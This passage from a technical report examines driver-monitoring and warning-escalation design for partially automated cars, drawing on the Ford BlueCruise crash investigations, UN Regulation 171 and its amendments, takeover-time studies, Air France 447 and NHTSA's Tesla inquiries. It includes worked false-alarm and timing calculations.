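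Whenever the driver looked at the phone, in either position, the monitor classed him as looking through the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly classed his gaze as on the instruments. It also correctly classed his looks just below the windscreen, except for one when the sideways phone made him move his head and the classification flickered between zones. The monitor could measure the direction of his gaze well enough, but its camera sits on the steering column and points up at the driver's face, so it cannot see what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

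The test used one man in a parked car, and he was three inches taller than the driver he stood in for. It is good evidence that the blind spot exists, but it cannot show how often drivers use it or prove what the Philadelphia driver was looking at. A wheel sensor might not have helped either, because she seems to have been resting her forearms on the wheel, and a touch sensor could easily have registered that as holding it.

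### What the investigators asked for and how Ford replied

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and asked Ford to provide it in its own cars. It said the monitors should warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over time, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time their warnings to minimize how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise, its partial automation system, is engaged, and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system. The NTSB repeated an earlier call for every new car to have technology that can detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving.

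Unlike the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, NHTSA has enforcement powers. It opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis.

In *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Noble quoted Ford spokesperson Amy Mast, who said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. This does not answer the criticism, because the timer reset as Ford had designed it to. Mast also called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". The Ford driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the other car. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford made a narrower claim, that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

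According to Noble, Ford also maintained that investigators had not found the operation of automatic braking or speed-limiting cruise control to be a factor in either crash. That is hard to reconcile with the probable causes, which mention the braking system's failure to detect the Honda and Ford's poor integration of speed control. Ford had already begun requiring drivers to have automatic braking on to use BlueCruise, starting with version 1.4.

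### Adding up the glances

The simplest way to fix the timer is to have it add up repeated looks away. Euro NCAP has one test for a single look away of more than 3 seconds and another for repeated short looks. The NTSB describes the second test as a running total, in which the car should detect distraction once the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only after the driver has looked at the road for a full 2 seconds.

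If a driver kept repeating the San Antonio pattern, the total would reach 10 seconds after a little over 12 seconds, while Ford's timer would never have passed 1.6 seconds. Raising the reset threshold from 0.2 seconds to 2 seconds also stops a token glance from resetting the count.

It is less certain that this rule would have warned the San Antonio driver in time. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this is probably too high. He received a warning 29 seconds before impact, at the end of a look away that had begun at least 5 seconds earlier, so most of that look fell outside the 30 seconds. If he then watched the road for 2 full seconds at any point, the count would have restarted. Nobody knows whether he did, because the monitor's detailed record covers only the last 5 seconds. He also received a warning 8 seconds before the crash and was looking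 at the screen again within about 3 seconds, so another chime of the same kind might not have kept his eyes on the road any longer.

A running total also needs a sensible definition of looking away. Ford's monitor counts only looking through the windscreen as paying attention, so a look through a side window counts against the driver. That may be tolerable on a motorway. But in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* (December 2026), Levin reported that the next generation of BlueCruise will start with motorway merges and interchanges and later extend to city streets, still under a driver's supervision. Good drivers look left and right often at junctions, and a monitor that penalised this would teach people to drive badly.

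Adding up glances away from the road doesn't solve the problem of the phone in the Philadelphia case. If the monitor mistakes a look at the phone for a look at the road, it adds nothing to the total, and a long look at the phone even resets that total to zero. Fixing this requires a way to see the phone, perhaps with a second camera higher in the cabin. Euro NCAP's protocol includes phones held at the upper left and right of the steering wheel, so Euro NCAP expects carmakers to find a way to detect them.

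### Why a good sensor gives many false alarms

Suppose a monitor detects 90 percent of lapses, and stays silent in 95 percent of the moments when the driver is attentive. Engineers call the first figure its sensitivity and the second its specificity. Both sound high, but neither is the chance that a given alarm is right. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common lapses are in the first place:

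share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The table applies this to 10,000 moments of driving, for a driver who is inattentive in 5 percent of them and one who is inattentive in 1 percent.

| | 5% of moments are lapses | 1% of moments are lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses | 500 | 100 |
| Lapses that set off an alarm | 450 | 90 |
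| False alarms | 475 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 49% | 15% |

The monitor is the same in both columns. The second driver is attentive more of the time, so they get more false alarms than the first and far fewer real ones. A more careful driver therefore has less reason to believe a warning, because a larger share of their warnings are false.

Raising the monitor's sensitivity would barely help, since even if it caught every lapse, only 17 percent of the careful driver's alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct with sensitivity still at 90 percent, specificity would have to rise from 95 percent to about 99.1 percent.

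Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring the monitor to flag inattention at two moments in a row before it raises an alarm. If the monitor's errors are independent, 77 percent of the careful driver's alarms will then be correct, but alarms will come later and sensitivity will fall from 90 to 81 percent. In a real car, errors are often not independent. For example, low sun that interferes with the camera now will probably still interfere with it a second later.

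An alarm that is right 15 percent of the time may justify a dashboard light, which barely disturbs an attentive driver, but not stopping the car. Ford faced a similar trade-off with the sensors that detect obstacles on the road. Stopped cars are rare on a fast motorway, while signs and bridges are common, so cruise control that braked for everything that looked stationary would usually brake when nothing was in the way. Ford chose fewer false alarms, which makes sense only if the driver is watching for the stopped cars the system misses.

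### Faces, glasses and light

A monitor's overall accuracy can hide large differences between drivers. The software may mistake heavy eyelids or naturally narrow eyes for closing eyes. Glasses reflect the infrared light that many of these cameras use to see in the dark, some sunglasses block it, and sunlight from the side can overwhelm it. A monitor trained mostly on one kind of face may also do worse on others.

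Suppose such a problem cuts specificity from 95 to 85 percent for one driver, who is inattentive in 5 percent of moments. That driver gets 1,425 false alarms in 10,000 moments instead of 475, and only 24 percent of their alarms are correct. If the monitor can lock people out of the automation after repeated warnings, it will lock this driver out more often than others who drive the same way.

Lower sensitivity is harder to notice because a driver whose lapses the camera misses gets fewer warnings and is unlikely to complain. Drivers who get too many alarms are therefore much easier to find through complaints and owner surveys than drivers who get too few.

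The public evidence on Ford's system does not establish how large these differences are. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the camera checks gaze and head position even when drivers wear sunglasses, but its accuracy may still vary with the lens. Both crashes happened at night, and the monitor still produced confident readings. The San Antonio driver wore glasses, and in the one saved image his left eye appears closed and his right partly open, but a single frame may have caught a blink. When planning the Dearborn test, the NTSB allowed for a gaze error of up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windscreen. The test had only one volunteer, so it could not show whether that limit holds for everyone.

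A manufacturer could settle how well its camera works across different faces, eyewear and lighting by measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each and publishing the worst results along with the average. When the camera cannot get a reliable reading, the system should report that it cannot see the driver's eyes rather than that the driver is distracted. The car could then use the wheel sensor and prompt the driver to hold the wheel, which is a weaker check but does not depend on the driver's face.

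### The cost of filming the overseer

A monitor that tracks a person's eyes records what they looked at and when. In each of the two crashes, the Ford's monitoring module saved a picture of the driver and several seconds of gaze data. The NTSB also describes two programmes that send data to Ford wirelessly. One logs speed, location and eyes-off-road warnings every second on roads where hands-free driving is allowed. The other covers a random sample of cars and, when the monitoring status changes, sends a short record that includes whether the driver was looking at the road. Ford removes identifying details for routine analysis but can still link the data to a particular car for an investigation.

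Drivers must agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, although owners can later opt out and keep using it. The person on camera may not be the one who agreed. For example, the Philadelphia car was registered to someone else with the driver's surname. Remote operators have even less choice, because their employer may own the camera and could use a record of their gaze to judge how hard they work.

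The best reason to accept monitoring is that the driver is not the only person at risk. All three people who died were outside the Fords, and none of them had any say in how closely BlueCruise watched its drivers. Investigators also learned from the gaze record that brief glances had kept the San Antonio timer from running out. They needed Ford's help reading the cars' data even to establish that BlueCruise was on.

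This is a strong case for having the camera but a weaker one for sending its output to the manufacturer. The car can warn the driver without storing pictures or using a network connection. It could process each image on board, discard it immediately, and record only which zone the driver was looking at, overwriting the oldest entries unless there is a crash. At the five readings a second that Ford's module already records, 30 seconds of gaze comes to 150 labels, about as much data as a text message. In San Antonio, those labels would have shown whether the driver had looked at the road for two full seconds at any point in the last half-minute.

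## Setting the order and timing of warnings

Because many alarms are false, an escalation ladder begins with a response that barely disturbs an attentive driver and moves to more disruptive ones as evidence of a lapse grows. The designer has to decide what each stage does, how long it lasts and what the driver must do to end it.

### The ladder as a set of states

Engineers can program a ladder as a set of states. The car is in one state at a time and follows fixed rules for moving between them. While the driver seems engaged, the car only monitors. After a lapse in attention, it moves to a reminder, such as a light, then to an urgent warning with sound or vibration, then to an order to take control, and finally to the fallback.

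The car normally moves up to the next state if the driver has not responded to the current warning as required within a set time. That time must be long enough for an attentive driver to respond, or the lack of a response is not evidence of inattention. Looking up takes about a second. A stage that requires steering needs longer, because the driver must also put down whatever they are holding and find the wheel.

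The rule for returning to a lower warning level needs more care, because a lenient one can make all the other rules ineffective. Ford's rule did this by letting a 0.2-second look at the road reset the timer. The driver's response should match the request, since a hand on the wheel does not show that the driver has looked up. The car should also keep a record of recent lapses after the driver responds, and perhaps allow less time before the next warning.

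How far the system should move back down the ladder also depends on what caused the lapse. McKerral, Mulhall and colleagues (2025), in *HMI Design in the Context of DMS and Automation*, distinguish distraction, which a driver can correct at once, from drowsiness, which effort or an alert is unlikely to improve much in the short term. If a drowsy driver opens their eyes at a chime and the system returns to its lowest state, the warnings will probably start again a few minutes later. It would make more sense for the car to stay in a state where it keeps suggesting places to stop.

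Sometimes the car should skip states in the warning sequence. If it is about to leave the stretch of road where it can steer itself, a driver looking at a phone needs an immediate order to take control. If the driver has already stopped paying attention three times in ten minutes, the car could reasonably start with a sound instead of a light.

### Starting quietly, then adding sound and vibration

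A driver looking at a phone is likely to miss a light on the instrument panel. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, unless the music is loud or they are deaf, and a vibrating seat or a tug on the belt can get through when sound does not. If each stage of warning uses a new sense, the driver is less likely to miss every warning for the same reason, and a lack of response is better evidence that the driver is incapacitated.

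McKerral and colleagues reached similar conclusions from a 2023 workshop with 23 participants from universities, carmakers and government bodies. The participants noted that visual alerts compete with whatever is distracting the driver. They suggested combining senses to make a warning more or less severe, and saving vibration for when light and sound had failed. They thought touch would work better than light for drowsy drivers.

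The workshop also produced two arguments for starting with a mild warning. If a monitor often raises false alarms, a severe response to each one will make drivers distrust it, and they may then ignore correct alarms. Drivers may also switch off a very unpleasant warning. McKerral and colleagues cite supporting research showing that people trust automation less when it is unreliable, but the workshop collected opinions and did not test any warnings on drivers. The case for a mild start is therefore plausible but mostly indirect. Five of the eight authors worked for Seeing Machines, a company that makes driver monitoring systems.

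Starting with a mild warning, such as a light, wastes seconds if the driver has fainted. Whether that delay is justified depends on how quickly the car can tell a long lapse from an ordinary glance away.

### What a few seconds of waiting buys

Suppose that 98 percent of a driver's looks away from the road are ordinary glances, which last 1 second on average, and 2 percent are long lapses, which last 60 seconds on average. Suppose also that both have exponential durations. This means that a glance is equally likely to end in the next instant however long it has already lasted, and that the share still going after *t* seconds is e^(−*t* ÷ average). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a look away is a long lapse, given that it has lasted *t* seconds, is:

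chance of a long lapse = 0.02e^(−*t*/60) ÷ [0.02e^(−*t*/60) + 0.98e^(−*t*)]

After 3 seconds, 95 percent of the long lapses are still going, but only 5 percent of the ordinary glances are. Long lapses were rare to begin with, but they now make up a much larger share of the cases that remain. The table shows how the odds of a long lapse change over time, how far a car travels by each point at 110 km/h, and how many ordinary glances would trigger a warning there.

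| Time looking away | Chance of a long lapse | Distance travelled | Ordinary glances that trigger a warning, per 10,000 looks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2% | 0 m | 9,800 |
| 1 s | 5% | 31 m | 3,605 |
| 2 s | 13% | 61 m | 1,326 |
| 3 s | 28% | 92 m | 488 |
| 5 s | 74% | 153 m | 66 |
| 8 s | 98% | 244 m | 3 |

Delaying the warning from 3 seconds to 5 removes almost seven in eight of the needless warnings, but the car travels another 61 metres with nobody watching the road. Delaying it from 5 seconds to 8 adds 92 metres and removes only 63 more needless warnings. That second delay would be hard to justify for a chime, but it might be worthwhile before something as disruptive as braking. Each step on the ladder can have its own threshold. The car could show a light at 3 seconds, when a warning is probably unnecessary, and sound a chime at 5, when one is probably needed.

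The example makes waiting look better than it should, because it counts a warning as needless whenever the driver would soon have looked up anyway. A driver who looks away for 4 seconds at 110 km/h travels more than 120 metres without seeing the road, whatever the reason. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, cites a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues in which glances of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. In the example, a warning at 2 seconds would be needless 87 percent of the time if its only purpose were to detect long lapses. It looks much better if the purpose is to shorten all long glances, although the driver would have to put up with a great many warnings.

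Real glances also do not follow two exponential curves, so a designer would need to measure them. According to McKerral and colleagues, studies of ordinary driving on real roads have found far fewer distraction alerts than a simulator study in which experimenters told drivers to find a song or look up a phone number. A designer who set the timings from simulator data could overestimate how common lapses are, and therefore how many warnings would be correct.

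### The limits in UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 sets legal limits on this trade-off for partially automated cars. UNECE's original text gives the latest time each stage may begin, and manufacturers can start it sooner. It has one sequence for drivers who look away and another for drivers who take their hands off the wheel, and both apply above 10 km/h.

| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
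|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Escalated request | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Order to take control | 13 s | None required |
| Start of the "driver unavailability response" | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

The driver unavailability response is the regulation's term for the fallback, in which the car stops itself. If a manufacturer uses all the time allowed, a car travelling at 110 km/h covers 153 metres before the first request to look up and about 550 metres before it begins to stop itself. If the driver's hands are off the wheel but their eyes are on the road, the car can cover more than 900 metres. The longer limit is reasonable because a driver watching the road can grab the wheel much faster than a driver who is reading can work out what is happening.

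The first warnings differ for the same reason. A request to put hands on the wheel can start with only a light and add sound or vibration when it escalates. A request to look at the road must include sound or vibration from the start, unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen the light.

The driver ends a hands request by holding the wheel and an eyes request by looking back at the road. Once the car has ordered the driver to take control, the driver can end the warning only by steering without assistance. While any of these warnings is active, the car must not begin a lane change or other manoeuvre.

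A driver counts as looking back only after looking at an area relevant to driving, which excludes the dashboard, for at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation requires it. That minimum is no longer than the look that reset Ford's timer, but the regulation partly makes up for this by requiring manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road or warning again immediately. Manufacturers choose the method, so two approved cars could treat the same pattern of glances quite differently.

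Manufacturers also have a lot of freedom over the order of the stages. A car may start at any stage, skip some, give several warnings at once, or delay one warning while another is active. This allows the sensible shortcuts described above, but it also means the table lists deadlines more than it describes what a driver will experience.

Finally, manufacturers must have a way to disable the system for the rest of the trip if a driver is persistently inattentive, at least when the car has begun to stop itself more than once. Under this minimum, a driver could ignore every warning until the car began to stop on a motorway, then take over and, the first time this happened, switch the assistance straight back on.

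### How the amendments changed the ladder

The UN revises its vehicle rules in numbered "series" of amendments. The 01 series for Regulation 171 became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months without an objection from any country applying the regulation, according to the United Nations (2025). It mainly lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) allows a car travelling on a motorway at up to 130 km/h to stop prompting the driver to keep their hands on the wheel.

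In exchange, the car must react sooner when the driver looks away. In hands-off mode, the limit for the first request is still 5 seconds up to 60 km/h, but then falls linearly to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h (about 3.9 seconds at 110). Tying the limit to speed makes sense because the harm from waiting depends on distance, but a car still travels farther before the first request at higher speeds, covering 83 metres at 60 km/h and 126 metres at 130. To keep to 83 metres at 130 km/h, it would have to warn after 2.3 seconds, which would more than triple the number of needless warnings in the worked example. The later stages keep their original spacing, so at 130 km/h the car must begin to stop itself after 16.5 seconds, or about 600 metres.

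The 01 series is also stricter about token responses. If a driver looks back at the road after a warning and then looks away again for at least 1 second within the next 2 seconds, the car must warn again at once. If the rule applies each time a driver looks back, the San Antonio driver would have triggered another warning by switching quickly between the road and the screen. That warning would probably have come too late for him to stop from 75 mph, but he might have braked or steered. The series also requires manufacturers to prevent drivers from satisfying a request to hold the wheel by just tapping it.

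Another addition requires the car, in hands-off mode, to detect when the driver's gaze has not moved for "a significant period" and ask for attention, even if the driver is looking in the right direction, because a driver who is watching traffic looks around. This could catch some daydreaming, and perhaps a driver staring at a phone held in front of the windscreen. The regulation does not define a significant period, so how much this check catches will depend on the manufacturer.

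The rule on disabling the system became much stricter. The car must now refuse assistance for at least 30 minutes, counting only time when the powertrain is on. This lockout applies once the car has started to stop itself. It must also apply no later than the second order to take control caused by prolonged inattention, or the third escalated request within 30 minutes. Manufacturers must also set their own limit on repeated milder warnings. Before the trip ends, the car must ask a driver who has lost the assistance to read the information about how the system works.

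The 02 series lets the car do more. Under the 01 series, a car could start a manoeuvre such as a lane change by itself only on a motorway, only while it was still prompting the driver to keep hands on the wheel, and only if it had not prompted the driver to look up in the previous 7 seconds. The April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), extends such manoeuvres to other roads and to hands-off driving, and strengthens monitoring and warnings. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), hands-off driving remains limited to motorways, and drivers must keep their hands on the wheel on other roads, including city streets.

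The responsible UN committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). If countries again have six months to object, the series cannot take effect until about the end of the year.

In January 2026 China's representative questioned whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. That explains why the rules changed so often but does not answer the question about evidence. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the new permissions brought these systems too close to automated driving, where the driver is not supposed to be supervising.

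ETSC objects that a driver who is looking at the road may still not be thinking about it. The introduction to the original regulation concedes that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is elsewhere. The shorter limits in the 01 series help with drivers who look away, but not with those who keep their eyes on the road and have stopped following the traffic. Hands-off driving may well make such drivers more common.

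In May 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles sent supplements to both the original text and the 01 series for a vote in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The 01 series supplement would allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between the two directions and no level crossings or junctions. The car would have to ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least 7 seconds before such a road ended. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a 3-second limit on counting a look at the dashboard as attention to driving. This seems to relax the original rule, which did not count looking at the dashboard as attention at all.

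### Guidance that goes beyond deadlines

Deadlines are easy to test, but a car can meet all of them and still have a poor safeguard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published broader advice in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021). The paper recommends reminders that escalate through several senses, followed by countermeasures for drivers who keep ignoring them. This part of the advice closely resembles Regulation 171.

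The IIHS recommendations also include ways to keep drivers involved before their attention lapses, through how the car interacts with them and which driving tasks it does for them. A ladder of warnings, by contrast, starts only after the driver has stopped paying attention. The recommendations also call for systems that work only in the conditions they were designed for and that people can use properly without training.

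Mueller and colleagues warn that adopting only some of the recommendations could make disengagement more dangerous. For example, if a carmaker added a gentle reminder but no consequences for ignoring it, drivers might feel reassured that the car was looking after them and have little reason to look up. Because Regulation 171 allows stages to be skipped and combined, it is more important that approval authorities judge the whole design as well as each deadline.

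*Road vehicles* (ISO/TS 5283-1, 2025), a technical specification from the international standards body ISO, reviews research on driver behaviour and existing rules, including Regulation 171, and then offers what it calls high-level considerations. It divides a driver's readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene, and it lists intention among the things to measure. The warning sequences in Regulation 171 deal with the first two by checking the driver's hands and eyes, but they have no stage for a driver who sees a hazard and relies on the car to respond.

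### When the timing is wrong

A warning can meet the legal limit and still come too late. Suppose a driver travelling at 110 km/h looks down just as a stationary car comes into view, and their own car warns them 5 seconds later. By then they have covered 153 metres, and they need about 125 more to react and brake, for a total of about 280 metres. Warning them after 3 seconds would shorten this by 61 metres. Any further protection has to come from automatic braking or from the driver not looking down at all.

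Warning much earlier causes too many false alarms. In the worked example, a car that chimed after 1 second would chime during 38 percent of all looks away, and 95 percent of those chimes would be for ordinary glances. Many would be for things a good driver does, such as checking a mirror or the speed, unless the monitor recognised these checks. Early warnings are therefore best kept very mild, and a 2-second glance may justify only a brief light.

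A sudden loud alarm may startle a driver into jerking the wheel or braking hard before they understand the situation. A partially automated car cannot ignore such a mistake, because the driver's actions take priority over the automation. Regulation 171 caps the force needed to override the steering at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. This low limit suits a driver who needs to swerve, but it also lets a startled driver turn the wheel by accident. Quieter warnings beforehand give the driver a few seconds to get their bearings, and designers have to weigh the loss of that time before skipping straight to the loudest stage.

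Attention warnings can also interfere with more urgent ones. If a collision warning sounds during a warning to hold the wheel, the driver has two alarms to interpret and perhaps a second in which to brake. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to give priority to emergency systems such as automatic braking, and lets them delay or suppress the attention warning. When the attention warnings resume, they should continue from the step they had reached, since the car may have braked without any help from the driver. Similarly, if automatic braking has stopped the car, the regulation does not allow it to drive on until the driver does something.

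## Handing control back or passing it to another person

When a system hands back control because the person has stopped paying attention, it gives the whole task to someone it has just found unfit for it. The expected-loss rule already excludes this as a fallback on a motorway. But many handbacks happen because the system has reached a limit. For example, a Level 3 car reaches the end of the motorway stretch it can drive, or a sensor fails, and a driver who was allowed to be reading has to take over. Even a driver who responds to the first chime needs time to get back into the task.

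### How long people take to resume control

Takeover time is usually measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers define a deliberate input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way down.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers took to resume control when nothing was wrong. Their 26 participants used a driving simulator at 70 mph, either monitoring the automation or reading a newspaper, and took over when prompted. Their response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017), in which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. People who were reading took longer on average, and their times varied more.

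Most other studies have found much shorter times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of the gap comes from urgency. Drivers in a typical experiment face an obstacle ahead, while Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when an experiment allowed more time. The 19.79-second average came from a study with a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats. The slowest person in the Southampton simulator probably didn't need all 25.7 seconds.

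The short average takeover times are not reliable either. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time they had to do so in an experiment, and most of the studies tested people repeatedly, but a real driver might go months between requests. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the averages left out participants who never responded.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what slows people down. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to their response time, and having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds. People took 1.41 seconds longer to answer a request that used only a light than one with sound or vibration. The figures for closed eyes and light-only requests each rest on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

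A system that allows only the average takeover time will give many drivers too little time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), lists an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, about 42 percent of the drivers would take longer than 4.33 seconds, 5 percent would take longer than 7.8, and around 1 in 80 would take longer than 10. At that rate, a million handovers would include around 12,500 that took more than 10 seconds, even with drivers who were awake. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their averages cannot be used to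 work out how much time is safe.

Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the experiments compared, drivers took over in an average of 2.65 seconds. The time that researchers recommended allowing left an average buffer of 6 seconds, so most of it covers what happens after the driver first acts. A longer allowance helps only up to a point, because a driver who gets a request long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm. The prediction is harder because, although a car can measure whether the driver's hands are free and where the driver is looking, research on measuring the driver's state of mind is at an early stage.

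### Touching the controls before understanding the road

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed each step of a takeover separately. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. One group drove manually, one monitored the automation, one read articles on a tablet and one played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to put down. The automated car drove at 120 km/h and signalled for help in five motorway situations. The table gives the time by which 90 percent of highly distracted drivers had completed each step, and the distance a car covers in that time at 120 km/h.

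| Step | Time after the request | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s | 100–133 m |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 200–233 m |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s | 233–267 m |
| First looks at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s | 400–500 m |

The drivers switched off the automation several seconds before most of them had checked what was beside or behind them. Their checks came up to 5 seconds later than manual drivers' did. Drivers who had only been monitoring the automation were also slower than manual drivers. A look in the mirror is only a rough sign of understanding, since a driver can look without taking much in, or already know that the next lane is empty. Still, a driver who has not looked at all cannot know whether it is safe to swerve.

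Nearly all the distracted drivers in this experiment could operate the car within the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows, but many had not yet made the checks needed before changing lanes. A car that treats a hand on the wheel as a completed takeover may therefore stop assisting too early.

### How a sudden handback led to the loss of Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 took over from the autopilot almost at once, but they still died in the crash. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report.

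On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. A sensor fault had caused the disconnection, and neither pilot had lapsed in any way that a safeguard would have detected.

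Within about a second, one co-pilot said he had the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. Meanwhile, the flight computers had switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilots therefore lost, within the same few seconds, the autopilot and much of the help that normally limits a pilot's mistakes.

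A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, too late to make the situation clear to the crew. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute.

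The stall warning stopped at about the same time, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the data became valid and the warning returned, whereas raising the nose silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

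This takeover was excellent by the usual laboratory measure, but the crew lacked a clear explanation of what had failed. The BEA found that no cockpit display plainly showed that the airspeed readings disagreed, and that the co-pilots had not trained for this failure at high altitude. Their mistakes also mattered, because holding a known nose angle and engine power would have kept the aircraft flying while they worked out what was wrong.

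An equipment fault can also coincide with a lapse in human attention. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. They could not recover once the autopilot disengaged. An earlier warning about the uneven thrust would have let them take over while the aircraft was still easy to control.

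### Tesla's late releases and late warnings

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a partial automation system, hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, while the average participant in Zhang and colleagues' studies needed nearly three seconds to act.

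The late release did not necessarily cause the crashes, because the drivers were responsible for watching the road throughout. Where video was available, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. All eleven had their hands on the wheel, and nine had received no attention warning until the final minute, if at all. The safeguard had failed earlier, because it treated hands on the wheel as evidence of attention. An alert several seconds sooner might have helped, regardless of when Autopilot released control.

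NHTSA later analysed a larger set of crashes in the same investigation, which led Tesla to recall the software over driver misuse. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 54 percent of 109 crashes. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with braking data, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. An attentive driver could probably have prevented many of the crashes. In the other 46 percent of the 109, the hazard was visible for less than 5 seconds, so a distracted driver would have had little time to do more than look up.

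A more recent inquiry concerns cars that may not have detected that they needed help. Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires a driver's supervision, relies entirely on cameras, so glare, fog and dust can obscure its view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

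NHTSA moved its inquiry to a more detailed stage in March 2026, and the inquiry now covers 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. Nine crashes among so many cars are too few to show how common the problem is, and NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others.

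In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raised the possibility that the drivers did not know the system was struggling or that they needed to intervene. It asked Tesla to break the process into intervals:

- from when the glare or fog first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay on
- from first detection until it alerts the driver
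- from the alert until it switches off

Each second lost in the first interval leaves the driver one second less, and a better chime cannot recover it. Regulators could usefully ask every carmaker for the same breakdown. Under the letter, the inquiry also covers any crash in which the system was on at some point in the 15 seconds before it, so a crash would still count if the system released control just before impact.

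### What a good handover contains

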